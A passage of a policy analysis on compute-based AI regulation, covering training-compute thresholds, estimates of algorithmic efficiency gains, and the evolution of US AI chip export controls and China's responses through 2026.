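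The case for the controls is strongest for the decades before clusters and cheap workstations. A supercomputer of the 1970s cost millions of dollars, needed special cooling and depended on engineers from its maker, and only a few companies could build one. Even a delay of two to five years was valuable while both sides were racing to improve submarines and missiles. Goodman and colleagues think all three premises held during the Cold War. In 1995 they still found at least 250 installed computers above the lower bound, and they argued that buyers who had to evade the controls paid more, waited longer and got no support from the maker.

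There is much less evidence that the limits helped in the late 1990s. GAO found in 1998 that, except for nuclear weapons, the government had not identified how countries of concern might use high-performance computers for defence, or at what speeds. The Stanford researchers had asked the American security agencies which countries could make good use of such machines and received few answers. In 2000, GAO counted 172 military applications that Americans had run on machines rated up to 28,000 MTOPS. The president's report on the new limit mentioned only 22 of them. The report therefore justified the limit poorly, but some of the applications may not have needed such fast machines. Nobody measured how much the limits had slowed Chinese or Russian weapons programmes, so they may have delayed some, even though they were late and leaky.

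### Chips then and now

AI controls have one clear advantage over the MTOPS limits in that they restrict the chips themselves, as well as the combined computing power of some data centres. The MTOPS limits restricted finished computers, even though the processors needed to build them were sold everywhere in office computers. Far fewer companies can make a leading AI chip than could assemble a workstation in the 1990s, and a large AI data centre needs far more chips than a cluster of personal computers did.

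The demand for computing is also different for AI. Designing a basic nuclear weapon is a fixed task, so computers eventually became fast enough and stayed that way. A company competing to train the best AI model needs more computing power whenever its rivals get more, so *A* rises with the frontier and can stay above *U* for as long as governments can still control the newest chips. If the danger is instead a fixed ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, computers eventually become fast enough, as they did for nuclear weapons design.

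China is also a more capable target than the Soviet Union was. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that Chinese companies absorb foreign technology and build on it, and that America's allies have more trade to lose with China than they ever had with the Soviet bloc. Under the Stanford test, China's own chips matter as much as smuggled ones, so once Chinese factories can supply enough computing power for a given use, *U* has passed *A* for that use, even if no American chips are smuggled.

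## Measurements: does training compute still track capability?

The MTOPS limits lost their value partly because ordinary machines became fast enough for the work that officials wanted to prevent. Limits on training compute can also lose value because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Regulators can correct the threshold every few years if this progress is slow, but faster progress may make it obsolete before a law takes effect. Published estimates of how quickly the required compute falls range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

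### Why regulators chose training compute

Heim and his co-author Leonie Koessler give six reasons for using training compute. It rises with a model's abilities, is hard to cut without weakening the model, and is easy to calculate. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and cloud companies can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. It also rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small companies. Test results are a better guide to danger, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and a regulator may want the developer to protect its systems against theft before training begins.

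For the main training run, a standard approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations (FLOP). The research group Epoch AI gives the same figure in its list of models above the EU threshold.

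Compute is still only an indirect measure of risk. More compute lowers a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text. Lower loss usually goes with more ability, and more ability usually with more risk, but Heim concedes that all three links are imperfect. Their errors accumulate. If the correlation at each link were 0.9 and the errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.9³, or 0.73. With 0.8 at each link, it would be 0.51. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured the link between ability and risk.

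Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against the measure in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, an open-weight model released in September 2023 with 180 billion parameters. Seven months later, the smallest Llama 3 model outperformed it with only 8 billion. The parameter counts exaggerate the difference in compute, because Llama 3 was trained on far more text, but by the formula above it still used only about a fifth of Falcon's training compute.

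Heim answers that such changes come gradually and that a crude measure is good enough for deciding which models to examine. Hooker's example doesn't refute this, because it shows the relationship shifting between generations of models, while Heim relies mainly on the relationship holding within a generation. His defence therefore depends on how quickly new generations arrive and how often regulators revise the threshold.

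### How fast the requirement falls

The standard estimate, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues, is that the compute needed to reach a given loss in predicting text halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls roughly threefold (2^(12/8)) each year. Ho and colleagues collected results from more than 200 language models and fitted an equation in which a model's loss depends on its size, training data and year.

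In December 2025 Epoch AI published a higher estimate, based on benchmark scores instead of text prediction. Epoch combined many benchmarks into one scale of ability and compared how much compute models of different dates had needed to reach the same point on it. It estimated that the compute needed fell each year by a factor of between 1 (no improvement) and 50, with a central estimate of 6.

That month, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours international limits on AI training, asked the narrower question of how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls. For each level of a combined benchmark score, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median rate of decline was about 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was about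 60-fold. He presented this as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

If the compute requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls tenfold in 12 / log₁₀(*r*) months. The last column of the table shows how much compute an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would require after two years at each rate.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Time to fall tenfold | Compute needed after two years |
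|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 6-fold | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a capability that now requires as much training compute as California's threshold will require only as much as the European threshold in a little over two years. At the fastest rate, it could by then require less than a three-hundredth of the European threshold.

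Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Ho and colleagues studied how well models predict text, which leaves out most of what developers gain by refining a model after its initial training. Heim cites estimates that such refinements can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. Scher's rates include these gains, but they also include gains from distillation, which requires a stronger model that someone else has already trained. His rates therefore indicate how fast others can catch up, and would greatly overstate how fast methods improve for a developer at the frontier, who has no stronger model to copy.

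Scher's method also selects extreme cases. A model is more likely to appear as a new record if Epoch underestimates its compute or its developer tuned it for benchmarks, and this makes progress look faster. Errors in the compute figures matter most over short periods. If the true requirement falls sixfold in a year, but the estimate for the later model is off by a factor of up to 2.2 in either direction, the calculated fall will be anywhere between 2.7-fold and 13-fold.

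Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues re-ran small training experiments with and without the main innovations since 2012. At that scale, these accounted for only a small part of the improvement that Ho and colleagues had measured. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as training runs grow, mainly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Small developers may therefore have gained less from better methods than the average suggests, which would slow the spread of abilities to runs far below the thresholds.

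A regulator who wants to cover a fixed ability should probably plan for a rate above threefold, because catching up brings an existing ability within reach of more people. But the evidence is too weak to justify writing any particular rate into law. With a range of 1 to 50, an automatic formula could become useless or extremely strict within two years.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers what this means for an international ban on training above a set compute threshold. As methods improve, governments would have to lower the threshold and monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, since these could eventually train a dangerous model. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics card would be enough, and controlling AI through compute would be hopeless. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, concludes that a ban lasting more than a few months would need restrictions on AI research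 itself, and admits that enforcing these across borders could be difficult.

### Models in the wrong order

A stronger model can also fall below a compute threshold that a weaker one reaches. In 2023 Inflection reported that it had used 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train Inflection-2, which put the model at the European threshold. Its successor, Inflection-2.5, did better across a range of benchmarks, but Inflection said that it had trained the new model with 40% of GPT-4's training compute. On Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

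Epoch nevertheless lists Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10^25, because it assumes that a better model from the same company must have used at least as much compute as the one before. That may well be correct, since the estimate for GPT-4 is rough, but an entry based on this assumption can't be evidence about whether better models use more compute.

The same problem affects many of the largest developers' models. Where a company publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch often estimates training compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It rates its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models on its list. Developers can easily measure training compute from their own records, but the public evidence that it still predicts ability comes from a rather small set of models.

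GPT-5 is probably another exception. In September 2025 Epoch AI judged that OpenAI had likely used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, a less capable model released that February, because OpenAI had concentrated on improving a smaller model after its main training run. This judgement is about how OpenAI divided its resources, and Epoch's numerical estimates don't establish which model used more compute, because they are nearly equal and the GPT-4.5 estimate comes from benchmark scores.

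### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Until about 2024, most progress came from scaling up pretraining, the long training run on text that gives a model its basic abilities. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, it published results showing that scores on a hard mathematics test rose with more reinforcement learning, and also when the finished model worked longer on each question.

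How reinforcement learning affects a threshold depends on what the rule counts. Heim recommended counting only pretraining in 2024, when later refinement usually took about 1% as much compute and the most he had seen for a large model was about 14%. Those proportions are out of date. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining (Ord 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*), so counting only pretraining would leave out about half the total. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act avoids this by including compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning, and California's SB 53 expressly includes reinforcement learning.

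Counting all the compute doesn't restore the old relationship between compute and capability, because an operation used for reinforcement learning may improve a model more or less than one used for pretraining. Ord estimates the extra compute for Grok 4 at about 10^26 FLOP but sees no great improvement in its performance, perhaps because reinforcement learning is very inefficient for such models. He calls this evidence inconclusive. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5 suggests the opposite, if Epoch's interpretation is correct. Two models with the same total compute could therefore have quite different abilities, depending on how their developers divided it between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

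Synthetic data also raises an accounting problem. Ord reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 partly on the output of many runs of o1. Recital 111 includes the compute used to generate such data in a model's total, but it doesn't specify how to divide that compute when a company uses the same data for several later models.

Training-compute thresholds don't count inference compute used after release, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing rules based on training compute attaches a duty to it. Ord cites research suggesting that a tenfold increase in inference compute can improve performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pretraining compute, though the benefit often levels off after a few tenfold increases. At those rates, a hundredfold increase in inference compute would match a 9- to 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, so a model trained with 5 × 10^24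 FLOP, half the European threshold, could perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Every answer costs a hundred times as much, and the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model, so a company with millions of customers can't easily offer this performance to all of them. Someone who wants help with one weapon needs only a few good answers and may be willing to pay for them. Ord makes this point about stolen models, and it applies equally to a model that anyone can download. The gains are largest for problems with answers that are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and probably smaller where the only check is a slow laboratory experiment.

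Changing the law to cover inference would be awkward because a developer completes a training run once and can report its size, whereas many customers use inference compute in varying amounts for as long as the model is available. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that the Act's phrase about computation used for a model's "training" can cover reasoning at the time of use without being stretched quite far. He also notes that the Act regulates models, while much of the risk may come from systems built around them.

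The shift toward inference has mixed effects on chip controls. If good performance takes a lot of inference, a rival who steals or downloads a model still needs many chips to use it widely, so withholding chips becomes more useful. But a developer can spread inference across many ordinary data centres, which are harder to notice than the single huge site that a large pretraining run has usually required.

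### How many models cross the threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold. They assumed the compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that developers would use 40% of it to train released models at first and 30% from 2027. They divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions observed from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

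| Released models | End of 2026, median (90% interval) | End of 2028, median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, all years | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, all years | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, that year only | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different calculation and reaches a similar result, with about 30 notable models above 10^26 at the start of 2027 and a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios. Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch's database, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. Kumar and Manning's intervals contain all the actual counts from 2020 to 2023, which they present as considerable evidence for their forecast, but they used data from those years to build it.

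Later counts are a better test, though they are incomplete. Epoch's list of 33 models above 10^25 runs to about the middle of 2025. Kumar and Manning's medians were 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, so 33 is close to what they predicted for the halfway point. Epoch also names 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold but can't rule out. Including all of them would bring the total to 55. The evidence for 2026 is looser. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the European threshold in the coming months. That is consistent with a forecast of about 32 more during the year, but also with many other forecasts.

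This growth adds work for the EU unit that evaluates the models, which had 36 staff shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With 77 models, each employee would have about two to evaluate, and with 165, between four and five. The actual workload should be lighter because the forecasts include models that companies have withdrawn or never offered in Europe, but it could be heavier if companies that modify a model acquire duties of their own.

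### Changing the European figure

Article 51(3), in the text on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. At a sixfold yearly improvement, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.4 in that time, so the procedure is fast enough if the Commission chooses to use it.

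Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the compute threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a summary of a press report on an internal note, lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and work on other criteria for systemic risk as a low priority. If this is accurate, the Commission was more willing to change the threshold's value than to change what it measures.

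The Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities" is a reason to raise the compute threshold. It covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which Heim reads as the most advanced at the time. Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, would reduce Kumar and Manning's median projection of models above it at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. That number would reach 81 by the end of 2028, so the change would delay the growth in the count by about two years.

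Raising the threshold would also exempt some very capable models. Negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in 2023. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, they will be 27 times as efficient after three years, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026 should match one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP using 2023 methods. That is about 13 times Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, one of the most advanced models at the time. Exempting such models makes sense if experience has shown them to be fairly harmless, which Heim accepts as a reason for raising a threshold. The fact that newer models have overtaken them is not enough reason on its own.

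The Act has a way to correct each kind of error, but the correction for harmless models above the threshold is more likely to work. Their providers can argue under Article 52(2) that the models pose no systemic risk, and have strong reason to do so. The Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold using other criteria, such as the number of users. But the developer has little reason to draw attention to such a model, so the Commission has to find it with its own small staff.

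### Relative and company-based limits

Kumar and Manning examine limits that move with the frontier. For example, a regulator might require reports for the next three months on any new model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They forecast that such a limit would capture a stable number of models, a median of 14 to 16 a year through 2028, because the threshold rises as training runs grow. This suits a regulator who wants to follow the most advanced models with a fixed number of staff, but like the index once proposed for the MTOPS limits, it is not tied to a fixed dangerous ability.

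One company's decision can also change other companies' duties. Epoch estimates that the largest model before February 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest would have applied down to 5 × 10^24. That month, xAI released Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26. If the threshold had updated immediately, it would have risen to 4.6 × 10^25 and excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of the time, which Anthropic also released that month and Epoch estimates used about 3.4 × 10^25. A regulator could reduce such jumps by averaging several large runs, but it would still need reliable figures for all of them.

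Another approach is to regulate the company instead of the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest using a developer's annual spending on AI research and development as the trigger, perhaps $1 billion. The total includes pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments, so a company can't avoid the trigger by moving compute between them. Accountants already know how to audit this spending. California's SB 53 partly takes this approach by reserving its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But these developers must also have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so the revenue test only narrows the group covered by the compute threshold. Revenue is also a poor measure of a new company that has raised billions from investors and sold nothing.

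*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, recommends that lawmakers provide for replacing a measure as well as updating its value. This is sensible because Heim's figures for refinement went out of date so quickly, but all the measures that are easy to check in advance are better at catching large, expensive projects. At Heim's 2024 prices, the final training run for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would cost about $70 million in computing. After two years of better methods, it would cost about $8 million at the threefold rate and $2 million at the sixfold rate, even if chips became no cheaper. A small company could afford either sum without approaching the limits on revenue or spending. Its training run would still slightly exceed the European compute threshold at the threefold rate, but would fall well below it at the sixfold rate.

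## The AI chip rules and the responses to them, 2022 to 2026

BIS has revised its AI chip rules roughly once a year since October 2022. Until 2024 it was mostly responding to companies that had found ways to stay within the rules' wording. From 2025 the US government also loosened or shelved several controls, and China began to reject chips that the US was willing to sell.

### Slower links

The rule of 7 October 2022 restricted a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing much like TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 GB/s. The newer H100 scored 15,832 and had links of 900 GB/s.

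The rules covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one. In November 2022 it announced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s. The H800, an H100 with the same slower links, followed in March 2023. Both chips did AI calculations as fast as the originals.

Link speed matters because developers split the training of a large model among many chips, which then have to wait for each other's results. Suppose a group of H100s spends 90 hours of a 100-hour job calculating and 10 hours exchanging data. On H800s, whose links run at 400 GB/s instead of 900 GB/s, the exchange takes 2.25 times as long, so the job takes 112.5 hours. The actual slowdown depends on the model and on how much of the exchange engineers can overlap with calculation. In October 2023 BIS acknowledged that chips outside its original rule could be nearly as good for training AI models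 as the restricted ones.

### Performance density

The October 2023 rule dropped the link condition and restricted any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. This caught the A800 and the H800. For weaker chips it added a second measure:

performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres

The rule treated data-centre chips bound for China as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
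|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence needed, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Seller notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Seller notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |

Without the density measure, a designer could in principle cut an H100 into quarters. Each quarter would have a TPP of 3,958, below the limit, and a buyer could order four times as many. But each would have a quarter of the area, so its density would be the same as a whole H100's, about 19, and far above 5.92. Lowering the density requires spreading the same processing over more silicon, which is expensive. A chip just under 4,800 TPP would need about 3,000 square millimetres to avoid even the notification requirement, nearly four times the area of an H100.

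The rule exempted gaming chips below 4,800 TPP. Nvidia's best gaming card scored about 5,300, so the company made a slower version for China that scored about 4,700. Tax economists would predict this clustering just below a threshold. It did little harm here because BIS was mainly worried about data centres.

BIS also began requiring licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, because it had learned from press reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. According to Mondaq, the licence requirement now applied to 43 countries, though BIS would normally approve sales to most of them.

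### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits and began selling it in China in early 2024. The chip performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. At that density, a chip needed notification only if its TPP was 2,400 or more, about 1.4% above the H20's.

The H20 has 15% of the H100's processing power, but its links to other chips are as fast, at 900 GB/s, and its memory is faster, at about 4,000 GB/s compared with 3,350. The 2023 rule did not take either speed into account. Fast memory is particularly useful for inference because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token of an answer. A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters takes up 70 GB. An H20 can read it 57 times a second and an H100 48 times, so the H20 answers a single user about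 a fifth faster.

A chip that serves several users at once can produce a token for each of them every time it reads the parameters, so with enough users, processing speed becomes the bottleneck. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the H20 can produce at most about 2,100 tokens per second and the H100 about 14,100. On these simplified figures, the H20 produces more tokens per second until a chip serves about 44 users at once, after which the H100 produces more. In training, where processing speed is usually the bottleneck, the H20 takes up to 6.7 times as long as the H100.

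BIS wrote the 2023 rule with training in mind, and the rule did much of what BIS wanted there. The best chip that Nvidia could freely sell to Chinese data centres had 85% less processing power than the best one it could sell before. But just after BIS wrote the rule, developers began to get much better results by letting finished models work longer on each question.

### Memory and chip factories

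In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. Only three companies, two South Korean and one American, made it in large quantities. The December rules aimed to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Chinese designers such as Huawei needed this memory for their own processors, and some Chinese companies had reportedly been stockpiling it for months. The rule did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor that Nvidia could legally sell, so it hindered Chinese competitors to the H20 but left the H20 on the market.

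Another gap was in the controls on factories that make chips to other companies' designs. In October 2024 analysts found silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in a Huawei AI processor, although the US had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. An order had apparently come through another Chinese designer. Under the October 2023 rule, it was a warning sign if a Chinese customer's product would combine more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory, but factories still had to notice it. In January 2025 a BIS rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), reversed the burden of proof by requiring factories to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted data-centre chip unless a trusted designer or packaging company vouched for it.

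### A worldwide limit that never applied

The AI Diffusion Rule, also issued in January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* describes its main limits. Eighteen close partners faced no cap. Most other countries could each import up to 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to nearly 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP per chip. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards the cap, and neither did chips for large cloud companies that met security conditions.

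Divyansh Kaushik, an analyst quoted in the article, thought the caps were meant to push companies into applying for this special status, which would let the US see who was using the chips. A national cap would also have limited how much computing power Chinese companies could rent in a country like Malaysia, without anyone having to identify the customers. Such rentals were already a known problem. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the rule came out, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies.

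Chip companies and many of the capped countries objected to the rule. In May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. For eighteen months, it did not replace them with any other limit on renting.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, which the 2023 rule had left out. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion, mostly on H20 stock and orders it could no longer use.

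In July Nvidia said that the US government had promised to grant the licences after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to the deal that restored supplies of Chinese rare earths. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. China had used its control of rare earths as leverage, and Nvidia had argued that a ban would hand the market to Huawei, but nobody had found a new way around the rule in those three months.

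In November 2025 the White House decided to block Nvidia from selling the B30A, a reduced version of its next generation of chips, in China, according to Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025), which cites a report by The Information. Nvidia had already sent samples to customers and was changing the design to try to win approval. By then, getting a chip into China depended as much on negotiation with the White House as on the published limits.

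### Licences for the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 and faster memory. In January 2026 BIS changed its rules to allow case-by-case review of chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The H200's TPP of 15,832 is more than three times the 2023 limit and 6.7 times that of the H20. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS names, has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS apparently set the new TPP limit just above a chip it had already decided to allow.

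The rule in the Federal Register (2026) sets several conditions. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to users in the US. The seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the US must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its cloud customers, and the application must list remote users from China and several other countries.

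The policy covers only chips that were on sale in the US when BIS published the rule. This responds directly to the A800 and the H20, because a designer can no longer make a special chip for China that fits just under the limits. A chip must be below both limits to qualify, so a designer can't compensate for slower processing with very fast memory, as Nvidia did with the H20.

The US also imposed a tariff on chips within the same performance limits, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes. H200s made in Taiwan for China must pass through the US, where the government collects 25%. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped to slow China's development of its own chips by allowing the sales, while still withholding Nvidia's newer generations.

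The policy was stricter towards Chinese companies abroad than at home. BIS still presumed that it would refuse an H200 for a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, although it might approve the same chip for the company's data centre in China. It was unclear for a time whether sales to such subsidiaries needed a licence, until BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement it had introduced in 2023 still applied. Wise explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* that the uncertainty was a side effect of abandoning the worldwide rule. That rule had rewritten the earlier requirement, and when BIS stopped enforcing the new text, exporters could not be sure how much of the requirement remained.

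### China turns chips away

In the summer of 2025, soon after the US agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Reuters reported that by November Beijing had told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Nvidia said its share of the Chinese data-centre market was zero.

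When the US approved the H200, Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they wanted, and considered requiring buyers to invest in domestic chips as well, according to Tom's Hardware. In January 2026 Chinese customs officers reportedly told import agents that H200s were not permitted.

The Stimson Center had argued that American bans helped Chinese chipmakers by reserving the home market for them. Beijing's measures kept part of that market reserved after the US had partly lifted its ban, so US permission no longer determines what China buys. If the US aimed to keep Chinese buyers dependent on Nvidia, its offer came late, because the Chinese government had already decided to accept worse chips for a while to build a domestic industry. Beijing may also have been bargaining for better chips.

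### The rule of November 2026

The remote-access rule, which BIS released on 16 November 2026, requires a licence if a supplier knows that a data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. For H100s the limit works out as

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96

so 757 of them stay below it and 758 exceed it. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so 334 of those are enough. The abandoned worldwide rule had allowed single orders of more than twice this size without a licence.

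The limit applies to the combined total across "linked data centers". If two sites share their work as a single system and each gives a Chinese company the use of 400 H100s, they count as 800. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes how the rule can also apply when the immediate customer is from an unrestricted country, if that customer rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Katten lists 24 restricted countries and Macau, and foreign subsidiaries of companies from these places count too.

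The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the chips are for, because BIS considers these countries likely smuggling routes. Recipients with US headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the sales each month. BIS also tightened the January 2025 factory rule, so designers from many countries, including these five, now generally need approval before a factory can treat their advanced chips as unrestricted.

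The rule is less absolute than the original chip ban. BIS will review licence applications case by case, whereas it normally refuses applications for direct sales to China. Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos for users, is exempt if the supplier reports it. Katten points out that this exemption contradicts the rule's introduction, under which operators of such systems need a licence after 90 days.

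### Legal authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports and re-exports of goods, software and technology, as well as transfers of them within a foreign country. Renting out computing power doesn't move any chips, so BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a transfer. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence can now in effect depend on the services that someone provides with a chip.

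Congress has treated regulating remote access as a power that BIS did not have. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the Remote Access Security Act, told colleagues that existing controls on physical exports did not cover remote use, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, as Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but the Senate did not. WilmerHale adds that BIS had urged Congress to pass it, apparently because BIS thought the law needed changing.

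The argument is probably weakest for data centres that already had Chinese customers when the rule came out. BIS gives them until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, but WilmerHale could not find the specific prohibition that the licence would exempt them from. If their use of the chips has not changed, it is hard to see what transfer has taken place. BIS has a better case for new shipments, since it has long set conditions on how buyers may use exported products.

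It may be some time before these doubts matter. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from the ordinary procedures for challenging federal rules in court, so the first real test may come when BIS tries to punish a company and the company fights back in court. Few data-centre operators will want that fight while they depend on American chips.

### Enforcement

BIS has few staff abroad and cannot directly see who is using a rented chip. The rule therefore makes suppliers question data centres, which are expected to question their own customers. If a data centre cannot or will not say who its customers are, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. This gives honest suppliers a strong reason to ask. It is less effective against a customer who lies convincingly or hides behind an unrestricted company, so Katten tells clients to be wary of resellers.

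It is unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. National Law Review describes it as applying to the computing power supplied to "a company", while WilmerHale refers to "companies". A provider with a hundred small Chinese customers could need a licence if BIS adds them together, but may not if it counts each one separately. Sites that share no work count separately, so a customer who needs many small, independent jobs could spread them among several suppliers. A large training run is harder to split, which makes the rule better suited to limiting training than inference.

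American pressure on foreign operators comes mainly from the threat of cutting off future chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the US may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. The US has been slow to carry out such threats in the past. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers. According to Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the department still had not put the company on its trade blacklist by November 2026, and Lutnick has faced criticism for this. The investigation may find no violation, but two years is long compared with the life of a chip generation.

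Disagreement within the US government could also weaken enforcement. In its announcement, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this wording as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule. BIS will still have to decide the licence applications.

### How long the gaps stayed open

The table puts the measures beside the responses to them. "Revision" includes decisions to loosen or abandon a rule.

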